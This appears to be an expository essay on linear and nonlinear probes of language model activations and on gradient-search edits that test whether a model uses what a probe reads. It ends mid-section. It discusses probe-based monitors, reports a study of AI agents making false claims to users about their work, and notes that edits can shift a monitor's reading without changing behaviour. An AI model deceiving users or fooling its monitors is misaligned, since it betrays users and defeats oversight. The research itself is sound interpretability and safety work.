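# Gradient search through probes as a test of their validity and a threat to probe-based monitors

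## What is a probe, and what does an accurate one leave unproved?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a request has harmful intent, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Researchers train the probe separately, without changing the network's weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that measure a network's temperature at many places at once. A probe can predict a property accurately even if nothing else the network computes depends on the information the probe uses.

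### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector of numbers called the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), each layer computes something from weighted sums of the stream's entries and adds the result back to the stream. The stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything that earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

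An activation, h, is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token position. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so h at layer 20 can still contain a quantity that layer 5 computed and layer 8 used, even if no layer after 20 uses it.

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) divides the model in two at the layer under study. The layers up to that point, f, turn an input x into an activation, h = f(x), and the remaining layers, g, turn the activation into an output, y = g(h). (Strictly, g also receives the activations at the other token positions, which matters when someone edits the activation at only one position.) The probe also takes h as input. The paper distinguishes the features of h that the probe relies on from those that g relies on. These may coincide or barely overlap, and training an ordinary probe does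 nothing to make them match.

### From activation to score

The commonest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

The score s is the probe's reading. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations. Moving h along w raises the reading, and moving h at right angles to w leaves it unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the reading into a probability. A small nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer between h and s, for example s = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b, where W, v, b and c are learned and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Such a probe can separate activations that no flat boundary can.

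To train either kind, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the model on each, and stores the activation at a chosen layer and token. An optimiser then adjusts the probe's parameters to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability the probe assigns to the correct label falls. For a linear probe the problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The researcher then scores the probe on examples held out of training.

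Accuracy is the share of those examples that the probe classifies correctly, and it requires a cut-off between yes and no. A common alternative, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), can be computed before choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a random example with the property gets a higher score than a random example without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

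Suppose a probe for harmful intent scores five harmful requests at 0.97, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. Of ten harmless requests, one scores 0.95 and the other nine score below 0.60. There are 50 ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in 46 of these pairs, because the one at 0.97 scores above all ten harmless requests and the other four each score above nine. The AUROC is therefore 46/50, or 0.92.

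To act on these scores, an operator has to pick a threshold score above which an alarm goes off. A threshold of 0.60 sets off the alarm for all five harmful requests and one of the ten harmless ones, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that set off the alarm, is 10%. An operator who cannot tolerate that many false alarms has to raise the threshold to 0.95, and the probe then detects only one of the five harmful requests. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold.

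Real probes can show the same drop. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained a probe to detect false claims that AI agents made to users about their own work. Its AUROC was 0.979. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught all 37 runs that contained such claims, but it caught only 21 (56.8%) at 2% and seven (18.9%) at 1%. These false-positive rates are per turn of the conversation, and a run has many turns. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent opportunities gives a 40% chance of at least one over the whole task.

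### Decodable, but used?

A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from a model's activations. A good score on fresh examples shows that the property is decodable, but not that the model uses it causally. Causal use would mean that changing how the model represents the property changes the output accordingly.

Since f computes h from the text, any information h contains about the text was already in the text. Alain and Bengio make this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem that a later stage of processing can hold no more information about its source than an earlier stage does. Layers do change the form of the information. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that linear probes misclassified 94% of held-out images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, although the last block cannot contain more information about the picture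 than the first. An accurate linear probe thus shows that f has put a property into a form that a weighted sum can pick up, but not that g uses it.

The agents in the deception probe's test runs were Google's Gemini models, but Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. GLM-4.7-Flash had made none of the false claims, but the probe could still pick them out with an AUROC of 0.979 because the evidence was in the transcript.

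In an older experiment with tighter controls, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense using the networks' internal vectors. Guessing would be 50% accurate. For one architecture, the probe reached 82.79%, compared with 82.93% for a probe on a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

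Much of that tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting from random word vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.48% to 61.40%. The pretrained vectors therefore explain a good part of the result, but not all of it. Ravichander and colleagues also tested an artificial language of a's, b's and c's, placing the letter c at random in strings where it had no bearing on the task. A probe could still detect whether c was present well above chance.

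Language models show the same separation during training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. After 1,000 training steps, probes could already read the target variable from the activations with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. But the largest model's own answer scores began at an AUROC of 0.524, close to chance, and passed 0.9 only in the final copy.

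A probe can decode a property that the trained model does not use. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add and multiply two-digit numbers. They tried to decode quantities such as the carry and the units digit of the answer, and succeeded in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity. They then applied three stricter tests: whether the activations form a recognisable geometric shape, whether that shape belongs to the quantity itself or to a related one, and whether erasing the shape's directions affects the answer. Of the 1,330 cases that went through these later tests, 46 met every criterion.

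That number is less damaging to probes than it sounds. The question of whose shape it was eliminated 81% of the cases, and about 42% passed the causal test taken alone. But passing the causal test does not establish which quantity is responsible. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the final digit can succeed by decoding the partial product. Looser correlations cause the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe for part of speech may be picking up word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

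A model may also use only some of the features that a probe relies on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into thousands of separate features, they listed the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights and the features to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features on one list were also at the top of the other. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller when averaged over five repetitions, at 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only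 ones. The probe's direction does affect the model's behaviour, but most of the features it weighted most heavily had little effect on the answer.

### When the probe does the work

A nonlinear probe raises a further doubt, because it may itself compute the property from other information in h. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict it. Nothing in a language model's training could have led it to represent these tags. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising tags.

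*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this check because the ideal solver of the random task is a pure memoriser and the task looks little like natural language. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the paper favours the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That seems right for measuring the amount of information. For a claim about what f has already computed, a weak probe is better evidence, since it leaves less for the probe to contribute. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a principled limit on the choice of probe. They prove that if a family of probes has bounded capacity, in a precise sense, and does not depend on the choice of coordinates, it must consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the simplest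 useful case.

### Evidence and alarm

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes, first used to find out what information can be decoded from which parts of a model, came to be used also to detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. A probe used for detection is part of a monitor, which combines a classifier with a threshold and a response and runs while the model is in use.

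High accuracy alone doesn't make a probe good evidence of how a model works. Belinkov points out that early studies largely assumed that the model uses the property the probe finds. If the model ignores that property, an explanation of its computation based on the probe is wrong, even if the probe is accurate.

A monitor can work even if it reads a property that g ignores, as long as the reading correlates with the behaviour on the inputs that actually arrive and the false alarms stay tolerable. Nor does it need information that is missing from the text. Gao shows that activations add no information to the full text from which the model computed them, but a small classifier may need less data or computation to find the property in the activations. In the Pythia models, Xun found directions that worked very well for reading a variable, yet pushing activations along them had no detectable effect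 on the answer in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. Such a direction might still be adequate for monitoring, though it would be useless for changing the answer.

If a probe's reading has no causal tie to the model's behaviour, the two agree only as long as nothing disturbs the correlation. The usual way to check for a causal tie, described in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), is to alter the property in the activation, feed the result to the later layers, and compare the outputs. One version follows the probe's own gradient, editing the activation h until the reading changes. If the output changes to match, the probe has probably found something the model uses. If the output stays the same, only the reading has changed, and a monitor built on that probe could be wrong in the same way. The remaining questions are when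 a matching change in behaviour is good evidence for a probe, and how much danger a change in the reading alone poses to a monitor.

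## How does a gradient search through a probe test it?

A gradient search keeps a trained probe's weights fixed and adjusts the activation until the probe gives a reading the researcher has chosen. The rest of the model then runs on the edited activation, and the researcher checks whether the output changes in the way the new reading implies.

### The algorithm

Tucker and colleagues set out the method in a form that works for any probe with a gradient, linear or not:

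1. Train the probe, then freeze its weights and the model's.
2. Run the early layers, f, on a text x to get the activation h = f(x), and make a copy, h′.
3. Choose the reading t that the probe should give. If it now reads a noun phrase as singular, t might be "plural".
4. Compute the probe's loss on h′, which grows with the gap between its present reading and t.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to h′. The gradient has one number for each entry of h′, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases.
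6. Move h′ a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the loss falls below a set level or stops improving.
8. Run the remaining layers, g, on h′ and compare g(h′) with the original output g(h).

Steps 5 and 6 make up the update rule:

h′ ← h′ − α ∇L(p(h′), t)

Here p(h′) is the probe's reading, L is the loss, ∇ is the gradient with respect to h′, and α is the step size. Training a neural network applies the same rule to the weights instead of the activation.

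A small example uses an activation with two entries, h = (1, −1), and a linear probe with weights w = (1, 2) and no constant. The score is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.27. The probe's prediction is "no", and the target is "yes", or 1. For a linear probe with cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to h is (probability − target) × w, which here is (0.27 − 1) × (1, 2) = (−0.73, −1.46). With a step size of 0.5, the update subtracts half of this gradient from h and gives h′ = (1.37, −0.27). The new score is 1.37 − 0.54 = 0.83 and the new probability is 0.70, so one step changes the prediction to "yes".

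Whether the output changes depends on g. If the later layers respond to the second entry, they now receive −0.27 instead of −1, and the output may well change. But if they respond only to twice the first entry minus the second, the output stays the same even though the probe's answer has flipped, because that quantity is 3 both before and after the edit, apart from rounding.

With a linear probe, every gradient is a multiple of w, so the search follows a straight line, and its steps shrink as the probability approaches the target. With a nonlinear probe, the path can bend because the gradient's direction can change. For example, in a probe with one hidden layer of ReLU units, only the units with positive input contribute to the gradient, and each step can switch some of them on or off. The algorithm therefore recomputes the gradient at every step.

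A change in the output is not enough to pass the test, because the edit may only have damaged the activation, and a model running on a damaged activation can produce almost anything. The researcher has to know in advance which outputs the edit should make more likely, so the property must have definite consequences for the task. Researchers have found such consequences in grammar, simple simulated worlds and a board game.

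### Edits that correct mistakes

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the test in *Under the Hood*. They studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that processes one word at a time and carries its internal state forward. The network sometimes gave a singular subject a plural verb, or the reverse, when several words separated the two. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from the internal state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. They then paused the network just after the subject, changed its internal state with a single gradient step of size 0.5 to move the probe's prediction towards the correct answer, and let the network process the rest of the sentence.

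The edit raised the share of sentences in which the network gave the correct verb the higher probability from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 …", the unedited network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the edit, "suggests" was clearly more probable, almost entirely because the probability of "suggest" had fallen. Predictions for the other words hardly changed.

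Giulianelli and colleagues took this as evidence that their probes had found features the network uses, rather than patterns that happened to match the labels. The rise in accuracy supports this interpretation, since random damage would be more likely to lower it. But the numbers are small. The test set had 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains were three of the 41 ordinary sentences and 18 of the 369 nonsense ones.

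In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) used the repeated search to let people give a trained system information it has no input for. In one experiment, they took simulated cars that had learned to cross a junction without colliding and blinded one car to its neighbours. Only 86% of runs then ended without a collision. A probe on the car's second layer could read whether another car was near the junction. When they used the probe to write the true answer into the blinded car's activations, 50 gradient steps at a time, the median success rate across five separately trained teams rose above 99%, as good as with normal vision.

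In another experiment, a "parent" agent moved around a small grid to find a stationary "child" agent, which signalled its position. When the researchers fed the child a false position, the parent never found it. Correcting the position in the child's activations raised the success rate to as much as 80%. The researchers did not need to know how the agents encoded their messages, because they edited only the child's representation of its position and the trained network produced the message.

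The effect was much weaker in an image classifier that sorted pictures into ten categories. Using linear probes to write in whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle raised accuracy from about 51% to 53% or 54%. The effect was weak partly because the hint can only help where the classifier has confused an animal with a vehicle. The approach is still in use. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) follows gradients through a nonlinear classifier to set the tone of a language model's replies.

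### One sentence, two parses

In these experiments the edit supplied the right answer. Tucker and colleagues wanted a test with two equally right answers, so they used ambiguous sentences. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" has two grammatical analyses, or parses. If the woman saw both the boy and the dog, the missing word is "were". If "the woman saw the boy" is a complete clause and the dog belongs to the next one, the missing word is "was". A model that uses the parse should favour "were" after an edit towards the first analysis and "was" after an edit towards the second. The method resembles adversarial attacks on image classifiers, but differs from them here because both targets are valid interpretations of the input.

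The models were two versions of BERT, a language model from Google that takes in the words on both sides of a gap. One version filled in missing words. The other had further training in answering questions by picking out a stretch of the text. Each model had two sets of sentences:

| Model | Example | What the parse decides | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | "was" or "were" | 243 |
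| Missing word | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | an adverb ("immediately") or a noun or pronoun ("she") | 60 |
| Question answering | The tall men and poor women who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt? | both groups or only the women | 192 |
| Question answering | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | the girl or the boy | 144 |

All four probe types predict aspects of the parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. A distance probe predicts how many links separate two words. It learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) approximates the distance between words i and j, in the notation of *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022). A depth probe uses the length of Bhᵢ to predict how far a word is from the root of the tree.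 The other two types are distance probes with two and three layers instead of the single matrix. Tucker and colleagues trained every type at each of 25 model layers, on 5,000 parsed sentences.

They then edited the activations towards each parse in turn. The optimiser used a learning rate of 0.0001 and stopped after 5,000 updates in a row failed to reduce the probe's loss. A limit of 50 gave similar results. To measure the effect on the "was/were" sentences, they took five candidate words (was, is, were, are, as) and added up the share of probability that went to the plural ones.

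This set-up allows two comparisons. The first, between the edited and original activations, can confuse the effect of the parse with the effect of any damage from the edit. The second is between the edit towards the plural parse and the edit towards the singular parse. Both edits start from the same activation and use the same probe and optimiser, so a difference between them is much harder to attribute to damage.

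In the missing-word model, the distance probes passed the test. Edits through the three-layer distance probe towards the plural parse raised the probability of plural words at layers 6 to 14, among others. At layers 4 to 21, they raised it more than edits towards the singular parse did. For the sentences about the dog and the vet, edits towards the adverb parse favoured adverbs more than edits towards the noun parse did at layers 5 to 19. The multi-layer probes had larger effects than the linear distance probe. Depth probes produced no consistent change, although they had also accurately predicted the structure of ordinary sentences. Tucker and colleagues concluded that this model uses something like tree distance to predict missing words.

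In the question-answering model, no probe produced consistent effects. The model's outputs changed, but the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of parse, which looks more like disturbance than a response to syntax. The edits had worked by the probe's measure, since trees reconstructed from the edited activations had the intended shape. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the model may not have learned to use the syntactic information the probes detect, but acknowledged that their result could not prove this. One alternative explanation, from *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), is that an ordinary probe may rely on only some of the places where a model stores syntax, so an edit leaves the others unchanged.

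All four probe types scored well on both models, but only the distance probes on one model passed the causal test. The experiment also complicates the advice to keep probes simple. The later layers can be used to check a complex probe separately, and the more complex distance probes did better here.

The approach also works on models that process text from left to right. Eisape and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to predict the successive steps of a parser. Their material included sentence openings such as "Even though the band left the party …", where the party may be what the band left or the subject of the next clause. They found that edits made through the probes could steer which continuation the model expected.

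### A board inside a network

A board game allows an exact prediction because its rules fix the legal moves in every position, whereas grammar allows only the rough prediction that one group of words should become more likely than another. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore needs to know what is on the board to know which moves are legal.

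Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, with 512 numbers in each activation, on the move lists of 20 million randomly played games. The network received only the names of the squares, such as E6, in the order of play, with no information about the rules, the colours or the shape of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memory of whole games cannot explain this accuracy, because a new network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games.

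They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% depending on the layer. On a network with random weights, the rates were between 26.7% and 28.9%, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could detect. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate that fell from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh, while on the random network it stayed around 26%.

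To test whether the network uses this board, the researchers chose one square, set the opposite colour as the target, and followed the gradient of the nonlinear probe's loss. They edited only the activation at the latest move. Later layers could undo this edit, because they also draw on the activations at earlier moves, which still carried information about the old board. In one example, an edit at the fifth layer changed the probe's reading of square C4, but by the sixth layer the reading had returned to the original colour.

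Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit. They changed the activation at a starting layer, ran the network for one layer, changed the result, and continued this way to the end. In the C4 example, the original colour eventually stopped coming back. The best starting point was the fourth layer, which meant five edits. Edits in earlier layers interfered with activations that did not yet reliably represent the board, and edits that began too late left the network too few layers to work out new moves.

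The test covered 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. For each position, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board (N) and took the network's N most probable moves. They counted as errors both the illegal moves in that set and the legal moves missing from it. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, because an illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one. The network therefore made about six wrong predictions per 100 reachable positions with the edits, compared with 134 without them.

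Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the network represents the board internally and that this representation plays a causal role in its predictions. The impossible positions strengthen the case because no game in the training data could have led to them, and a disturbance that merely confused the network would not produce the correct legal moves for such a board. At each layer, however, the edits override whatever the network would otherwise have restored. The result therefore shows that later layers will act on an altered board if it is imposed often enough, but it does not show how much effect a single, lighter change would have.

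### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe can read the board from the same Othello network if the squares are labelled according to whose turn it is. When black is about to move, a black disc is "mine" and a white disc is "yours", and when white is about to move the labels swap. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty was right 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. The Othello result at first seemed to show that the network stores its board in a nonlinear form because the earlier probes used the black and white labels.

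The swap explains why the original linear probes failed. A "mine" direction in the activation means black on one move and white on the next, so a probe has to combine that direction with whose turn it is to recover the colour. A weighted sum cannot combine them this way, but a hidden layer can. The successful nonlinear probes were therefore probably doing a small computation of their own on top of a linear representation.

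With the new labels, the edit also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's weight vector for the desired state, multiplied by a constant, to the activation at each layer. For a linear probe, that vector is the gradient of the score for the desired state, so the whole search reduces to one step of fixed size per layer. They also tried erasing discs, which the earlier study had not done. Average errors on 1,000 positions were as follows:

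| Edit | Changing a disc's colour | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Gradient search through a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Simple addition worked at least as well as the search. As in the earlier study, it succeeded only if the researchers edited enough layers. They suggested that information from unedited layers survives in the residual stream, or that the network partly repairs itself after a change.

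Nanda and colleagues present their finding as adding to the earlier one rather than refuting it, which seems right. Both kinds of edit changed the predicted moves correctly, so the network does use the state of the board. But the nonlinear probe for black and white passed the test even though the network appears to organise the board by other categories. A successful edit can therefore show that the model uses the information without showing that the model represents it in the form the probe assumes. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious categories for a person looking at a board, but finding a legal move only requires telling one's own discs from the opponent's.

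Their other experiments suggest that the network may use other methods alongside the board representation. Late in the game, it often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly, so it may have some shortcut for nearly full boards. Edits to the board representation still worked in that phase, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 for no edit, so a successful edit does not rule out other methods.

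The main result has held up in later work. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained similar networks on pairs of games with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from a probe for one game changed the predicted moves in the other almost as well as directions from the matching probe. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that the original evidence might be a side effect of using probes. They trained seven language models on Othello and compared the models' internal representations directly. The representations matched closely after a linear mapping, which supports the idea that the models share a board layout, but this comparison does not test whether they use it.

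### When only the reading changes

Othello also provides a clear example of the opposite outcome. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited activations one layer at a time. They had the network process one of two possible next moves in a game, then changed the activation so that a linear probe decoded the board the other move would have produced. If the network used the board at that layer, its predictions should have shifted toward those it makes after the other move.

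Editing the eight-layer network's representation of the board in the middle layers changed its predicted moves to match, especially early in the game. Editing it in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probe was about 99.5% accurate there, close to its best. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network completes its representation of the board by the middle layers and uses it there. The residual stream would then carry the board to the last layers, where a probe could still read it but no later step would use it. A one-layer network played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from its activations, but editing the board did not change its moves in the expected way. A four-layer network behaved like the eight-layer one.

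The same probe design, with the same labels and nearly the same accuracy, can pass the test at layer 5 and fail it at layer 8, so the result applies only to a probe at a particular layer of a particular model.

Tucker and colleagues expected that some edits would change the probe's reading without changing the model's output. They considered such cases worth finding and wrote that one "indicates a misalignment of probe and model reasoning". One possibility they raised is that the probe over-interprets the activation, for example by doing its own parsing instead of only detecting the model's. Tiwari and colleagues saw the same mismatch when they changed features that only their truthfulness probe weighted heavily. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, report an extreme example from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Edits along the direction of an accurate probe for people's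 birth years brought the model's answers no closer to the intended decade than no edit at all.

This mismatch is stronger evidence about the probe than about the model. In the Othello network, an edit at a single layer could fail because the next layer restored the old board, but repeating the edit made it succeed. A researcher who stopped after one layer might have concluded that the network ignores the board. Researchers would want to see edits fail at other layers, when repeated, and with differently trained probes before concluding that a model does not use a property.

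## Is the edited activation a counterfactual or an adversarial example?

If an edit changes a probe's reading but the model's behaviour does not change accordingly, the search may have fooled the probe without changing the property it is meant to detect. Researchers who study image classifiers and automated lending had already encountered this ambiguity, because the same formula produces both explanations of a classifier's decisions and inputs that trick it.

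### One formula for explaining and for fooling

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have led a classifier to a different decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, give the example of a bank customer who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such explanations for automated decisions under European data protection law. An adversarial example also comes from a small change to an input, but the change makes the classifier err, as when an image classifier labels a turtle as a rifle.

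Both searches look for the point nearest to x that the classifier labels differently. A common way to write the problem is:

minimise (s(x′) − t)² + λ d(x, x′)

Here s(x′) is the classifier's score for the changed input, t is the target score, d measures the distance from the original input, and λ sets the weight on distance. Tucker and colleagues ran nearly the same search, with an activation h in place of x and a probe as the classifier, but they included no distance term. Their search may well still stop near h, because it starts there and takes small steps.

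The formula has terms for a score, a target and a distance, but none for whether the new point really has the property. Its solution could therefore be an informative counterfactual or an adversarial example.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method return the same point. For a linear score s(x) = w·x + b and a penalty on squared distance, the best counterfactual change simplifies to:

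δ = (t − s(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ)

DeepFool, a standard method for generating adversarial examples, moves a point by −s(x) w / ‖w‖². This change and the counterfactual's become identical as λ shrinks to zero, provided t is 0, which is the score on the boundary between the labels. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial method moves the point by a constant times w, and it matches the counterfactual if that constant is (t − s(x)) / ‖w‖². Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared two methods that search through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data. These methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and are allowed to change every feature.

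When these conditions don't hold, the solutions can differ, but the paper proves limits on how far apart they can be, and the limits tighten as the original point gets closer to the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues also ranked features by how much each method changed them, using real records for predicting income and deciding on bail. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.91 to 0.97 for Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool, and 0.90 to 1.00 for the two generative methods.

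A linear probe meets the linearity condition exactly. In the earlier two-number example, with h = (1, −1) and w = (1, 2), the score is −1 and the nearest point on the boundary is (1.2, −0.6). A search for a counterfactual and a search for an adversarial example would both end at this point.

### Four candidate differences

According to Browne and Swift, Wachter and colleagues accepted that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought that work on adversarial examples used the wrong measures of distance, ones that favour tiny changes to many variables. For explanations, they suggested measuring distance by adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable typically varies. Counterfactuals found this way tend to change only a few features, or just one, such as income, so a person can follow them.

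Browne and Swift reply that an edit can make few changes and still not be an explanation. Other researchers have made image classifiers mislabel pictures by altering a single pixel. That change is sparse and visible, but it does not explain the classification. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that the right distance depends on what the user wants, so distance cannot define the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples.

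Distance still matters a great deal to the result. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely sit on comparable scales, so someone has to decide how many pounds of income equal one year of age. The entries of an activation do not even have units. In the two-number example, suppose again that the later layers respond only to twice the first entry minus the second, which starts at 3. All three edits below bring the probe's score to exactly 0:

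| Distance to keep small | Edited activation | Quantity the later layers use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary straight-line distance | (1.2, −0.6) | 3.0 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 |
| Largest change to any one entry | (1.33, −0.67) | 3.33 |

The model's output could stay the same or move in either direction, depending on a choice of route that has nothing to do with the model. The optimiser can determine this route without anyone noticing. Plain gradient descent on a linear probe follows w, the shortest route in straight-line distance. Tucker and colleagues used Adam, which scales each entry's step by the recent size of its gradients. On a linear probe, Adam moves every entry by about the same amount, which is the route in the last row.

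Wachter and colleagues' other proposal was closeness to real data. They drew on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. In their view, an adversarial image lies outside the space of real images and so does not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying because adversarial images still work after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera. An attacker may also prefer a realistic image because people are less likely to notice it.

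Realism is worth having, but it does not distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because methods for producing both now build it in. Pawelczyk and colleagues matched two generative methods, one designed to produce counterfactuals and the other adversarial examples. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2023) passes adversarial changes through a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to keep them close to natural pictures, and offers the results as explanations.

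Freiesleben explains why an unconstrained search so often leaves the region covered by the training data. An image classifier's training pictures fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, there are only a few labels, and pictures with different labels lie far apart. The nearest point with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable there. Much the same is true of probes. A probe for singular and plural has two labels and perhaps a few thousand training examples, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

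Browne and Swift argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are mathematically the same and differ in what the changed numbers mean. A customer can make sense of a change in income, for example, but not of a change in the redness of one pixel. They apply this to a network's inner layers too. If researchers knew that a certain neuron responded to hubcaps, they could explain that a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" had that neuron been more active. But Browne and Swift note that some neurons respond to cats, foxes and cars, and that others have no discernible meaning.

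The name of a probe's direction, such as "plural", comes from the labels the researcher trained the probe on. The edit is supposed to test whether the model also treats that direction as plural, so the name can't be used as evidence that the edit has that meaning in the model.

Meaningful features don't rule out deception either. The number of pets someone has is an easily understood feature, but in one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming two more pets than they have.

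Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly, so a single point can be both. Suppose an image classifier always gave the right label. The picture nearest to a given 3 that it labels 9 would then be a picture of a 9. That picture is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, that a counterfactual must be the nearest point with the new label, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough for its purpose.

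This is the most convincing of the four proposals because it depends on a fact about the edited point, not on anyone's purpose. But it requires the point to have a true label. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have none, and that the definition of an adversarial example does not apply to them.

### Judging an edited activation

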